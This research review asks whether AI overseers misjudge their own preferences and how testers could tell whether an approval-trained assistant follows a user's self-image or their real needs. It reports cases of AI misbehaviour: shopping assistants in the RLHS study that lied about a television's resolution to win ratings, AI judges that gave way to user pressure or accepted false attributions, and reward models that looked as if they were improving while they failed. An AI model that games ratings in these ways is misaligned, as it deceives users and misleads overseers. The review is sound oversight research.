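For ordinary matters, the true share may be near the bottom of the table. *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* reports two studies in which people predicted how they would feel over the next day or week, or about an upcoming unpleasant event. They could consistently tell which days and events would make them feel better or worse than usual, and their errors were small. Predicting a mood isn't the same as knowing which report you prefer, but the result is a reason not to assume that people are generally badly wrong about themselves.

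An overseer who is rarely mistaken about themselves on average can still be mistaken often on one topic. Suppose a tenth of their cases involve criticism of their own work, and they are mistaken about themselves in 20% of those and in no others. They are then mistaken in only 2% of cases overall, so a clean record across all their cases would do little to show whether the AI tracks their self-image or their preferences. Twenty clean cases drawn only from criticism of their work, however, would again favour the self-image tracker by 67 to 1. Testers should therefore check flag rates separately for each topic.

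### What common checks can detect

The argument so far applies only to inspection that relies on the overseer's self-image. The manager can't find the error by asking themselves what they like, but anyone with the file server's records could see which reports the manager goes back to.

We can sort checks by comparing their results for two managers who both believe they prefer short reports, only one of whom is right. A check that would give the same result for both can't detect the mistake. If the results would reliably differ, the check can detect it, and if they would differ only some of the time, the check detects the mistake only sometimes.

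| Check | What the result depends on | Can it detect the mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Written review criteria that describe the overseer's taste | The overseer's beliefs when they wrote the criteria | Blind |
| Spot audit by the overseer, or by someone applying their instructions | The same beliefs | Blind |
| Rating on arrival | Beliefs, mixed with immediate reaction | Blind or partly blind |
| Satisfaction survey after use | Beliefs, mixed with memories of what happened | Partly blind |
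| Spot audit by an outsider who has records of use | What the overseer did | Not blind |
| Check of choices or outcomes | What the overseer did, or what happened to them | Not blind |

A check that isn't blind can still be wrong, so a tester still has to defend the choice of measure.

Criteria that describe the overseer's taste pass on any mistakes to every reviewer who applies them, even though written criteria look more objective than a quick thumbs-up. Reviewers can therefore agree and still be wrong. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine AI judges were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. A developer who relied on unanimity would have been most confident about those items.

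*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) recommends using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that AI judges share. For preferences, a trusted example would be a case where the tester has evidence of the overseer's preference other than the overseer's own account. Criteria can also avoid the problem by referring to events. For example, "contains the figures the manager looked up last month" depends on what the manager did, whereas "no longer than one page" repeats what the manager believes.

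Ratings can reflect a mistake once the person has noticed it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users of Anthropic's Claude. The share of thumbs-up was above average in conversations showing that a user had adopted a false belief with the assistant's help, but well below average in those showing that a user had acted on the assistant's advice or adopted its value judgements against their own values. The researchers identified many of the latter cases by the users' expressions of regret, so the low ratings partly reflect how they selected the cases. Still, the contrast is consistent with people marking down the mistakes they recognise and approving of the ones they don't. The method also missed any regret that users felt later and never mentioned in the conversation.

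A later survey leaves more time for regret to appear. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had eight people rate their conversations with AI assistants immediately and again about 44 hours later, when a related email arrived. In the 71 conversations with both ratings, trust fell 32 times and rose eight times. Participants attributed their changes of mind more to trying the advice or checking it elsewhere than to the passage of time. One had relied on ChatGPT when confidently telling colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned from a colleague that the policy no longer existed. The study is small, and most of the conversations were about homework.

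Larger simulated experiments support this. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants on ratings from a language model that played the customer. When the simulated customer rated the assistant right after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training, but the real value of the purchases fell below zero, so customers would have been better off buying nothing. The assistant learned, for example, to claim that a television had 8K resolution when it didn't. When the simulated customer saw how the purchase turned out before giving a rating, both satisfaction and real value rose.

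Unlike those customers, who were mistaken about the television, the manager is mistaken about themselves, so a later survey helps them only if it asks the right question. If the question is "Were you happy with the length?", the manager will answer from the same mistaken belief. "Did you have to look anywhere else for a figure?" is about something that happened, and the manager who relies on long reports will say yes more often.

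### Would overseers notice in time?

One might expect the problem to correct itself, since a manager who gets only memos will keep running short of figures in meetings and should eventually realise that memos don't suit them.

Overseers will sometimes notice these errors. *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors* (Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein, 2023) offers a theory of when people discover that they are wrong. It assumes that people pay attention only to information that seems useful given what they already believe. In one example, a patient wrongly thinks that colds go away quickly only with a certain medicine. She carefully tracks how fast she recovers with it but sees no reason to track her untreated colds, which would prove her wrong. Her mistake can last indefinitely even though all the evidence is available to her.

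The manager is in a similar position. They notice each missing figure, but because they are sure they prefer memos, they have no reason to count how often figures are missing or to compare with the weeks when they had a long report. They are more likely to notice the pattern if the missing figures contribute to a problem they already track, such as missed deadlines. A newcomer who isn't sure which format works better may also notice sooner, because they have a reason to compare the two.

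In this theory, people can see how every option would have turned out, including those they didn't choose. The manager sees less, because a self-image tracker rarely sends them a long report. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues also point out that delegating to an algorithm can help a mistake persist, since people who have others answer their questions may never learn that they asked the wrong ones. Overseers also can't easily tell which assistant understands them better. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), people chose between two AI agents, and only 56% picked the one that predicted their choices better, which was not significantly above chance.

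People can also miss their own errors because they misremember what they predicted. In *Why Don't We Learn to Accurately Forecast Feelings?*, Meyvis, Ratner and Levav (2010) asked football fans three days before the Super Bowl how happy they would be five days after it if their team lost. On a seven-point scale, the 19 fans of the losing team who cared about the game had predicted an average of 3.95. Their actual happiness was 4.89, but they remembered predicting 4.47, which made their error seem about half its actual size. Supporters of John McCain showed the same pattern after the 2008 US presidential election. *The hedonic expectancy gap*, a review of why people put off healthier habits, also concludes that experience doesn't reliably correct people's expectations of how they will feel.

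People may even defend a choice they never made. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* describes an experiment in which people picked the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice, sometimes after the experimenter had secretly swapped the photographs. They reported the swap in only 13% of those trials. It also presents pupil measurements as evidence that people can detect a swap without reporting it. If overseers also half-notice that an output doesn't suit them, their approval may depend a little on their actual preferences, which would weaken the effect.

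Meyvis and colleagues also found a partial remedy. People learned more from their mistakes when the researchers reminded them of their actual predictions. Before switching to memos, a manager could write down how many meetings a month they expect to enter without a figure they need, and then have someone else keep count.

Even an overseer who notices the error may do so too late to keep it out of the training data, because the developers record each approval on the day the manager gives it. If the manager realises after six months that they rely on long reports, the data already contains six months of thumbs-up for memos, which the developers would have to find and relabel.

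## Choosing a measure of actual preference and finding where overseers misjudge themselves

To test whether an assistant follows a manager's self-image, researchers first have to find out what the manager actually prefers, and they can't do that by asking. All five realistic measures have faults.

### Five candidate measures

One option is to offer choices with real stakes. The manager might get a memo each week unless they give up half an hour of an analyst's time to get the ten-page report instead. A manager who keeps giving up the time probably wants the long report. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, used mild stakes of this kind by having people choose between films and then watch the trailer of one they had picked. Stakes discourage careless and merely polite answers, but they do much less to prevent sincere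 mistakes, because a manager who wrongly believes they prefer memos will take the memo every time. The choices are more informative if the manager has recently worked with both formats.

A tester can also work backwards from many past judgements to the weight that a person gives each feature of an output. The usual method is a version of the Bradley-Terry model in which each output's score is a weighted sum of its features. With two features, brevity and completeness, the gap between the scores of reports i and j is

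r_i − r_j = w_b × Δb + w_c × Δc

Here Δb and Δc are how far i exceeds j on brevity and completeness, and w_b and w_c are the weights. Suppose brevity has a weight of 0.5 and completeness a weight of 1. A memo that is 2 points briefer than a long report and 2 points less complete scores 1 point lower overall, so the manager picks it about 27% of the time. The tester sees only the choices and looks for the weights that best fit them. If the manager says that brevity matters most but the fitted weights favour completeness, the manager may be mistaken.

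Inferred weights don't depend on any single odd choice, and they can reveal a preference that the person couldn't have stated. But estimating them takes a lot of data. Morris and colleagues concluded from simulations that they needed about 100 choices per person to estimate weights for nine attributes. Chen and colleagues, who had a median of six conversations per person, could estimate individual weights only poorly. More data doesn't help when two features always occur together. If every long report is also more complete, the tester can't tell from the manager's choices which of the two the manager cares about. The weights also have to be inferred from choices other than the ratings under test, such as which reports the manager forwarded to colleagues.

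Judging blind means judging an output without knowing where it came from. Suppose the manager says they prefer reports written by people to reports written by AI. If they read a mixture without labels and consistently pick the AI's reports, their belief about who writes better can't explain the result, unless they guessed the source. Blinding is of little use for the memo and the ten-page report, since anyone can see which is longer. It can also hide something the manager has good reason to care about. They may want to know that a human checked the figures, and a test without labels can't detect that preference.

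The manager could also try each format before judging it. They might get memos for four weeks and long reports for another four, in random order, and then choose which to keep. They would then be choosing after seeing what each format does for them, just as Liang and colleagues' simulated customers gave better feedback once they knew how a purchase had turned out. However, the trial is slow, a busy month can make either format look bad, and people get used to what they have. A count of events is a safer measure than a satisfaction score, which would again reflect the manager's beliefs.

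Finally, the tester could show the manager all this evidence and ask what they stand by on reflection. One manager might look at the file records and admit that they need the long reports. Another might say that they reopen them out of anxiety and would like to stop. The file records could look the same for both managers, and only reflection can separate a preference from a habit they regret. But reflection relies on the manager's own account. A manager attached to their self-image may explain the records away, and a persuasive tester may talk them into a preference they don't have. Endorsement after reflection can therefore support another measure but shouldn't be used alone.

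### Fixing the measure beforehand

A tester who tries all five measures and reports whichever one shows a conflict will find conflicts that don't exist. Suppose each measure has a 10% chance of showing a false conflict when the manager's belief is accurate, and the errors are independent. The chance that at least one of the five does so is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. The tester should therefore choose the measure, the period it covers and the margin that counts as a preference before seeing any results. They should also record the manager's stated belief before either of them sees the results.

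It is safer still to count a case as a conflict only if two measures both contradict the manager's self-image. The table below gives the share of apparent conflicts in which the overseer was right about themselves, assuming that each measure is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the other.

| Share of cases in which overseers are mistaken | False conflicts with one measure | False conflicts with two |
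|---|---|---|
| 20% | 31% | 5% |
| 10% | 50% | 10% |
| 5% | 68% | 19% |

If overseers are rarely mistaken, most of the conflicts that a single measure turns up are errors in the measure. The drawback of adding a second measure is that the two will disagree in 18% of cases, which the tester has to set aside. The tester should report how many cases were set aside, since a share much higher than 18% would suggest that the two aren't measuring the same thing. The tester should also name both measures before seeing the results. Someone who could choose any two of the five afterwards would have about an 8% chance, rather than 1%, of finding two that both contradict an accurate manager.

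These figures rely on the measures failing for different reasons. Two measures that share a fault are little better than one. For example, awkward questions from the manager's boss could lead the manager both to reopen long reports and to keep them after a trial. File records and endorsement after reflection make a better pair. Reflection tends to err towards what the manager already believes, so if the manager gives up a belief after seeing the records, that is fairly strong evidence against it, and much stronger than the evidence for a belief the manager keeps.

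The belief and the measure must also concern the same outputs. "I like short reports" might be true of routine updates, while the file records cover quarterly reviews. Chen and colleagues list this kind of mismatch among the reasons people's stated priorities may fit their behaviour poorly even if they know themselves well. Other reasons include preferences that vary with context and noise from averaging too few judgements.

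### Whether there is a fact to be wrong about

All of this assumes that the manager already has a preference to find. Many psychologists think that people often construct a preference when someone asks for one, instead of recalling one they already have. Paul Slovic argued this in a 1995 article, *The Construction of Preference*, and he and Sarah Lichtenstein edited a 2006 book of the same name. Their best-known evidence comes from bets. People often choose a good chance of a small prize over a small chance of a big one, but many of the same people put a higher price on the second bet when asked to price both. They pay more attention to the odds when choosing and to the money when pricing, so it is hard to say which bet they "really" prefer.

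When asked what reports they like, the manager might think of what a busy person ought to want and say short ones, but then want the long one when they need a figure on Thursday afternoon. If no deeper preference underlies these two responses, the manager has no hidden preference for long reports to be mistaken about.

Even if people's preferences are stable, inferring what they want from what they do requires an assumption about how well they act on their wants. A manager who reopens the long report every week may prefer long reports and be acting sensibly, prefer memos but have a bad habit, or even hate long reports and be systematically bad at getting what they want. All three accounts predict the same file records. In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because some of the absurd accounts are about as simple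 as the sensible one. Observing more behaviour doesn't help either, so the tester needs an assumption that doesn't come from the behaviour, for example that people who keep going back to a document usually find it useful.

Requiring two measures to agree protects against noise and the faults of a particular measure. It does not answer Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, because a strange enough account of the manager's errors will fit both measures. The link between behaviour and preference is still an assumption, and a reader who rejects it can also reject the label "actual preference".

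If both objections succeed, the tester can no longer say that the manager is wrong about themselves, but can still observe that the manager says they prefer memos while their use of reports favours long ones. Whatever preferences turn out to be, a test can distinguish an assistant that follows the manager's statement and sends memos from one that follows their use and sends long reports. Developers would want to know which one they have trained.

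The tester can also check how far the first objection applies in a given case by repeating each measure on different days and with different wording. If the manager says "short" nine times in ten but relies on long reports nine weeks in ten, both patterns are stable and they conflict, so it makes little practical difference whether we call one of them a preference. If the answers change with the wording, any assistant has little to track, and the case makes a poor test.

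### The reasons people give for their choices

The classic evidence that people misjudge themselves is about the causes of their choices. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a stall where 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. From left to right, the pairs were chosen by 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of people (Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani, *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*). Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and virtually everyone denied that it had played a part when asked directly.

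Later studies of position have had mixed results. Nakajima and colleagues list some in which people favoured the right, some in which they favoured the middle, and some in which position had no effect. In an earlier experiment in a mock shop, researchers put a blood-pressure cuff on one arm of each shopper so that they would reach with the other. Shoppers who used their right hand took 62% of their items from the rightmost row, and those who used their left took 63% from the leftmost. A tester who compares two AI outputs should therefore randomise which one appears on which side.

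People can also credit something with an influence it didn't have. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a harrowing passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the emotional impact readers reported, but 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. An overseer could make the same mistake about a feature of an AI's answers, such as worked examples or a friendly opening, and ask for more of it even though it has no effect on them.

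Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people asked why they did something usually judge what would plausibly cause someone to act that way, rather than consulting a memory of the process. Their accounts are right when the plausible cause is the real one. In an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, participants read a job applicant's file in which the researchers varied five details, such as her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee. Participants then said how much each detail had affected their judgements. Their accounts correlated 0.94 with the true effects for their judgement of her intelligence, where everybody knows what ought to count, but −0.31 for how much they liked her. People who guessed the effects without seeing the file were about as accurate on every judgement.

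If people form beliefs about themselves this way, a manager who has absorbed the idea that busy people want short reports may repeat it as a fact about themselves. Several managers in the same company might then share the mistake.

The stocking study doesn't show that the shoppers were wrong about their preferences, however, because the four pairs were identical and none was better than the others. A shopper who said she liked sheer stockings may have been correct about that and wrong only about why she picked the rightmost pair. Nisbett and Wilson also acknowledge that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that they themselves chose situations where they expected people to be wrong. But the two researchers were no better at predicting what would influence participants than the participants were at reporting it. A tester who guesses by intuition where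 overseers misjudge themselves will probably do no better.

### Swapped choices

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) ran the original experiment with secretly swapped faces in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. Each of the 120 participants judged 15 pairs of faces, with swaps in three of them, and participants reported only 13% of the swaps at the time. Counting every later sign of suspicion raised the figure to 26% at most. Participants didn't report more swaps when the two faces were very different than when they were similar.

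People explained the swapped choices with as much confidence and detail as the real ones. Some praised features that only the swapped face had, so those features can't have been why they made the original choice. Others described the face they had actually chosen, so they must have remembered some of their original reasons.

How much people failed to notice is now in dispute. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, 64 people took part in computerised versions of the experiment, then were told about the swaps and asked to identify them. The researchers estimate that people had noticed 65.5% of the swaps they hadn't reported. The figure was 83% for colour photographs but only 29% for black-and-white faces. Some people thought they had pressed the wrong key, and others took the swaps to be part of the experiment. This memory test could overestimate noticing if people guessed correctly, or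 underestimate it if they forgot what they had noticed. Even so, a person's silence about a swap is poor evidence that they missed it. People also reported fewer swaps when they had been unsure of their original choice, and some of them may have changed their minds.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) applied the method to the kind of annotation used to train AI. Fifty paid annotators each compared 20 pairs of AI responses from the public dataset behind *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant*. After some choices, they saw a new page with one response, labeled as their selection, and were asked to justify choosing it. On four trials per person, the page showed the response they had rejected.

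Annotators did not object to 182 of the 200 swaps (91%). In one case, the annotator had picked an answer explaining that people linked Lucifer with Venus because the planet shines brightly in the morning sky. After the swap, the annotator praised the answer they had rejected as specific and accurate, although it said that Lucifer is a planet. Of the 50 annotators, 39 objected to none of their four swaps.

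The justifications make this result less dramatic, since annotators gave reasons for the wrong response in only about a quarter of the swaps they didn't object to. Of those 182 swaps, 42 had justifications that drew on the swapped-in response, 69 had justifications that drew on the response the annotator had chosen, and 71 had justifications too vague to trace to either. Nine annotators who never objected described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. Many of the choices may also have been close calls, since the annotators agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time.

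The page also showed one response at a time, which made the swap harder to spot than on a rating platform that keeps both responses on screen. Language models did most of the coding, though Wu checked the sorting of the justifications by hand.

The annotators clicked on their choice before the swap, and developers record that click in ordinary training, so the 91% isn't an error rate for training data. Wu's result bears instead on the practice of asking overseers to explain their ratings and treating the explanations as a record of what they value. If people can write a fluent justification for a response they rejected, their justifications are weak evidence of the reasons for their choices.

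Choice blindness also doesn't show that people hold false beliefs about their general preferences. An annotator can fail to notice that their chosen answer has been swapped for another and still know that they like answers with sources. A mistaken self-image requires a belief about what they prefer across many cases and a pattern of behaviour that contradicts it, and swapping experiments measure neither. These experiments do support the idea that people construct some of their preferences. Wu cites earlier studies in which people who accepted a swapped face or political opinion later moved towards it.

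### AI judges and corrupted labels

Developers who distrust human explanations might turn to AI judges. Wu had 15 language models each choose between the responses in 200 pairs and explain their choices, then calmly told them they had chosen the other response. Nine models almost always corrected the mistake, accepting it at most 1.5% of the time. The other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time.

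Many of these models were probably relying on their own earlier text. When Wu had them first answer with only a letter and no reasons, four became significantly more likely to accept the false attribution. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still rejected it almost every time, perhaps because they reread the responses they had compared. Pressure had a much larger effect than misattribution. Across 13 models, when the user correctly stated the model's choice but insisted that the other response was much better, the median model switched 91% of the time. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

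Wu also trained reward models on human comparisons after reversing some of the labels. In one small model, reversing about 16% of the labels halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses. In a larger model, halving the gap took about 33%. Ordinary accuracy tests showed little of this damage. The small model's accuracy on fresh pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, and by 4.5 points with 30% reversed.

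Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs that were the closest calls nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing them on the clearest 30% left it largely intact. Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. The model trained with half its labels reversed did no better than picking at random, yet the scores it gave its picks kept rising as the number of responses grew. The failure is no surprise, since reversing half the labels makes them random. The rising scores are more worrying, because a developer watching only those would think the selection was working.

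A mistaken self-image that most overseers share would do different damage from Wu's random reversals. The same mistake would appear in both the training and test labels, so a model could learn it and still show no drop in accuracy.

### Comparing reported and inferred weights

Research that compares the weights people report with the weights inferred from their judgements comes closest to measuring a mistaken self-image. Chen and colleagues cite Slovic and Lichtenstein (1971), Reilly and Doherty (1992), and a meta-analysis by Karelaia and Hogarth (2008) to support the conclusion that the reported and inferred weights match only partly. The meta-analysis is mainly about how accurate judgements are, so it is weaker evidence of how well judges know themselves.

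Morris and colleagues argue that the older studies probably mischaracterised people's self-knowledge. Many assumed that everyone chooses by giving every attribute a graded weight and adding them all up. In Morris and colleagues' experiments, only 40% of people did. The rest took short cuts, such as deciding by a single attribute or counting the attributes on which one option was better. Someone who chose homes by size alone, and said so, could seem to misjudge their own preferences if the researcher fitted the wrong kind of model.

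To allow for this, Morris and colleagues had people make 100 choices between two homes to rent or between two films, with each option described in a table by nine attributes. People then reported how much each attribute had mattered to them and which shortcuts they had used. The researchers fitted several models to each person's choices and compared the best-fitting weights with the reported ones. The correlation averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. Excluding people who had used only one attribute, which is easy to report, lowered these figures only slightly, to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

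These people also knew more than an outsider could have worked out. Nisbett and Wilson had argued that an accurate account shows self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's. Morris and colleagues showed each person's choices to someone else and paid that observer for accuracy. The observers' correlations were lower by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. The results also surprised specialists. On average, 147 decision scientists predicted a correlation of 0.44 for homes.

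This is the best evidence against the idea that people are strangers to themselves, and it counts against expecting overseers to be badly mistaken. A student thesis by Farber (2026) points the other way. Of 471 people who made 27 choices between foods, only 12.9% named the attribute that their choices suggested mattered most to them. Picking one of the nine attributes at random would succeed about 11% of the time. But 27 choices are far fewer than the 100 that Morris and colleagues found necessary, so the low figure may reflect imprecise estimates more than poor self-knowledge.

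Supervising an AI differs in several ways from choosing an imaginary home to rent, as participants did in Morris and colleagues' study. The participants saw every attribute named in a table, knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they chose, and described their choices immediately afterwards. An overseer reading a long answer has to pick out its features unaided, and may have written their standing instruction to the assistant months earlier.

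The choices in these experiments may also have followed people's beliefs about themselves. Someone who thinks they care about a good kitchen will pick homes with good kitchens on a screen, and will accurately report having done so. After a year in one of those homes, they might find that traffic noise mattered far more. A close match between reported and inferred weights shows that people know how they judge, but it doesn't rule out the manager's error, which is to make judgements that don't match what they would prefer after living with the result.

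### Where mistaken self-images are most likely

Overseers are least likely to be wrong about what they want in familiar choices that they make often and that depend on a few named features. For example, a programmer who says they want code that passes the tests is probably right. Overseers also seem to judge their own preferences better when they care about the subject. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* cites a study in which children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate noticed about 85% of swaps. It also cites studies in which people with strong opinions noticed more swaps than people with weak ones.

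People are more likely to be wrong about why they preferred an answer when the real influence doesn't look like a reason. Few people would accept that they preferred an answer because it came second, or because the one before it was terrible. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be especially blind to influences like these, and to things that failed to happen, such as a memo leaving out a figure. They also expected people's explanations of their judgments to become more stereotyped as time passes, which is a reason to distrust general instructions written long ago and never revised.

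Another place to look for misjudgment is in beliefs that reflect well on a person, such as the belief that they welcome criticism or want to hear both sides. Morris and colleagues suggest that people may have motives not to know what drives their social choices. None of the experiments described here, including theirs, tested this, so looking there is a guess.

Weak preferences about unfamiliar things need more care. People miss or accept more swaps when they were unsure of their choice, but these are also the cases where the idea that people build preferences on the spot is most convincing, so there may be no existing preference for the overseer to be wrong about. A tester will do better with a topic on which the overseer's behaviour and stated belief are both consistent but disagree with each other.

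Asking overseers how well they know themselves won't reveal which ones are wrong. In Morris and colleagues' studies, people's accuracy about themselves ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and none of the traits they measured reliably predicted it, including scores on questionnaires about self-reflection and insight. The tester therefore has to compare each overseer's beliefs about themselves with their behaviour, topic by topic.

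The choice of topic greatly affects how many cases a tester has to screen. Suppose a tester wants 50 genuine conflict cases and uses two independent measures, each wrong 10% of the time. If overseers are mistaken about themselves in 5% of cases on a topic, the tester would have to screen about 1,200 cases. If they are mistaken in 20%, about 300 would be enough.

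## Checking whether approval follows stated priorities or immediate reactions

Training for approval produces an AI that models its overseers' self-image only if overseers approve of outputs that fit what they believe they prefer. A manager who clicks thumbs-up on a memo may be applying that belief, or may just like that the memo takes two minutes to read. A tester can't tell which from the click alone, so they need many judgements of outputs that differ in several ways, and a record of what each overseer said mattered before judging any of them.

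### Setting up the comparison

Regression can help to separate these influences by inferring the weight that overseers give each feature of an output. Suppose each overseer has said how much several attributes matter to them, and the tester has measured each attribute in every output. In simplified form, overseer i's rating of output j is

rating_ij = baseline + Σ (β_k + γ_k × P_ik) × x_jk, summed over every attribute k

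Here x_jk is how much of attribute k output j has, and P_ik is how far overseer i's rating of that attribute's importance is above or below average. β_k is the number of points a typical overseer gives for one more unit of the attribute. γ_k shows whether overseers who say the attribute matters more also reward it more.

If β is 2 and γ is 1.5 for accuracy, an overseer who rates accuracy one unit more important than average gives 3.5 points for each unit of it, and one who rates it one unit less important gives 0.5. If γ were zero, both would give 2 points, and their stated priorities wouldn't help predict how many points they give for accuracy.

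The tester should also include features nobody mentioned, such as length or the number of bullet points. If these features receive most of the weight and γ is near zero, approval probably follows something other than stated priorities.

A positive γ doesn't show that approval follows a mistaken belief, because people who say they value accuracy may be right about themselves. To separate belief from preference, the tester also needs an independent measure of actual preference and enough cases where the two conflict. Choosing those cases deliberately reduces the number of judgements needed. If belief and preference have a correlation of 0.9 across the outputs, estimating a separate weight for each takes about five times as many judgements as if they were uncorrelated, since 1 / (1 − 0.9²) is about 5.3.

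One way to measure immediate reactions is to show each output for a few seconds to people who don't know the overseer's priorities and ask how appealing it looks. This misses reactions peculiar to the overseer, but it keeps the overseer's stated beliefs out of the measure.

### What people rewarded in AI answers

Chen and colleagues used this kind of regression, though without a measure of actual preference. Their data came from PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Crowdworkers first rated, from 0 to 100, how important it was that an AI's answers be factual, helpful, safe, creative, well written, open to several viewpoints and in line with their own values. They then held a few conversations. In each, up to four models answered the opening message, and the person scored every answer from 1 to 100.

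This gave 29,347 scored answers from 21 models. The researchers compared only answers to the same message from the same person, so a generous rater or an easy question couldn't distort the results. They also adjusted for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared on the screen.

Nearly everyone said that helpfulness and factuality mattered, with average ratings of 89.6 and 88.7. The main analysis therefore used relative priorities, meaning how highly each person rated one attribute compared with the others.

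The researchers then measured 12 features of each answer's text. They designed seven to match the seven priorities. For factuality, for example, they counted numbers and capitalised words per 100 words, so a wrong date raises the score as much as a right one. The survey hadn't asked about the other five. The table gives the weights of nine of the 12 features, in rating points per standard deviation of the feature.

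| Feature of the answer | Matching survey priority | Rating points |
|---|---|---|
| Length | None | 5.56 |
| Similarity to the person's message | Helpfulness | 3.69 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | None | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | None | 1.93 |
| Freedom from cut-off or repeated text | Good writing | 1.58 |
| Phrases that introduce other viewpoints | Several viewpoints | 0.65 |
| Numbers and capitalised words | Factuality | −0.51 |
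| Praise or validation of the user | None | 0.09 |
| Words of caution | Safety | 0.05 |

Length had the largest weight by a clear margin, but most of the variation in people's ratings came from things the researchers hadn't measured. A person's highest and lowest scores in a conversation were typically 52 points apart. The model and screen position alone explained about 20% of the variation within conversations, and adding all 12 features raised that to about 26%.

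Stated priorities didn't predict how much weight people gave to the matching text measures. The average γ across the seven measures was 0.09, with a standard error of 0.08, so it wasn't distinguishable from zero. For example, people who put factuality first gave no detectable extra credit for numbers and names.

The result changed when the researchers replaced the text measures with each model's reputation. After each conversation, participants had rated their favourite answer on attributes such as factuality and creativity. For each participant, Chen and colleagues averaged the other participants' ratings of each model, so that nobody's own opinion counted twice. People who gave an attribute higher priority did give higher scores to models that others perceived as strong on it. The average γ was 0.93 when the researchers tested reputation separately, and 0.85 when they put it in the same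 regression as the text measures and a third measure that combined all 12 features. When they matched each priority with a reputation for a different attribute, the average was −0.06, so people who prioritised factuality weren't simply favouring models with a good overall reputation.

After each conversation, participants could write feedback in their own words, which the researchers searched for requests for shorter or longer answers. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight. Each standard deviation towards "shorter" went with a weight 0.78 points lower, or 0.68 points lower when the researchers counted only requests from earlier conversations. Participants' priorities among the seven attributes added no detectable information about this weight.

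This applies to the manager, whose belief that they like short reports is closer to a request about length than to an abstract priority. People who make such requests do seem to approve accordingly, but only partly. Someone one standard deviation towards "shorter" would still give length about 4.8 points instead of 5.6. The search also found only about a fifth of the requests that a human reader would have found. The typical answer was 57 words long, so even a "long" answer in this study was far shorter than a ten-page report.

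Some people probably do reward shorter answers. Chen and colleagues estimated that the weight people put on length averaged 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people, on a scale that adjusts for how widely each person spreads their scores. If the weights follow a bell curve, about one person in eleven gives higher scores to shorter answers. We can't tell from the data who these people are, because estimates from two halves of the same person's conversations barely correlate.

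### Other explanations for the gap

Judged by the text measures alone, people seem not to know what they reward. Chen and colleagues consider three other explanations.

The researchers' text measures may have missed what people meant. Their data supports this explanation, because most of the measures had little connection with how factual, helpful or safe people found the answers.

Averaging may also make the reputation measure look better than it is. A model's reputation combines many people's opinions, so it contains less noise than a measure of one answer. Participants also tended to see the same models as good at everything, with an average correlation of 0.92 between reputations for different attributes. When the researchers removed this general reputation for quality, the average γ fell to 0.29 but stayed clearly above zero.

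People may want different things at different times, and one survey answer can't describe a preference that changes with the question. Length raised scores by 1.68 more points in conversations about controversial topics than in unguided ones, and its effect was also larger when the person had written a longer message.

The choice of measure affects other comparisons of this kind. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) compared the features people said they used with those their responses showed them using. Participants who relied on very few features still named relatively many as relevant. The gap between reports and behaviour differed between groups of participants when the researchers compared the sizes of the weights, but they detected no such difference when they compared the order of importance. Reporting only one such comparison could make overseers look much better or worse at knowing themselves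 than another would.

The PRISM results modestly support the idea that approval follows stated priorities, as long as the tester measures attributes the way people perceive them.

### When an answer only seems factual

Overseers may sincerely try to reward what they say they value, but rely on superficial signs to judge whether an answer has it. This is a third possibility, besides approval that follows their beliefs and approval that ignores them.

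In the PRISM data, length was the text feature most strongly associated with how factual people found an answer, while the density of numbers and names had almost no association. The links were weak, and people gave these opinions only about answers they had already chosen, so they may have rated those answers highly on every quality. But if longer answers do seem more factual, someone who wants facts will reward length even if they never wanted longer answers.

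Experiments support this more directly. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that longer explanations made people more confident that an AI's answers were right but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect AI answers.

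*Search Arena* (2025) analysed people's votes between AI systems that search the web. Citations that supported the claim next to them had a weight of 0.29 in voters' preferences, and irrelevant citations had a weight of 0.27. Voters seem to have rewarded the presence of a source without checking what it contained.

Some overseers are harder to satisfy. *SciArena* (2025) found that voters on a platform for questions about scientific literature clearly preferred citations that were relevant and correctly attributed. Length mattered less there, with a weight of 0.14 compared with 0.33 in Search Arena. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that people marked down answers whose citations didn't match the reference list, although longer answers still won more often. People probably check more carefully when they know the subject or when an error is easy to see.

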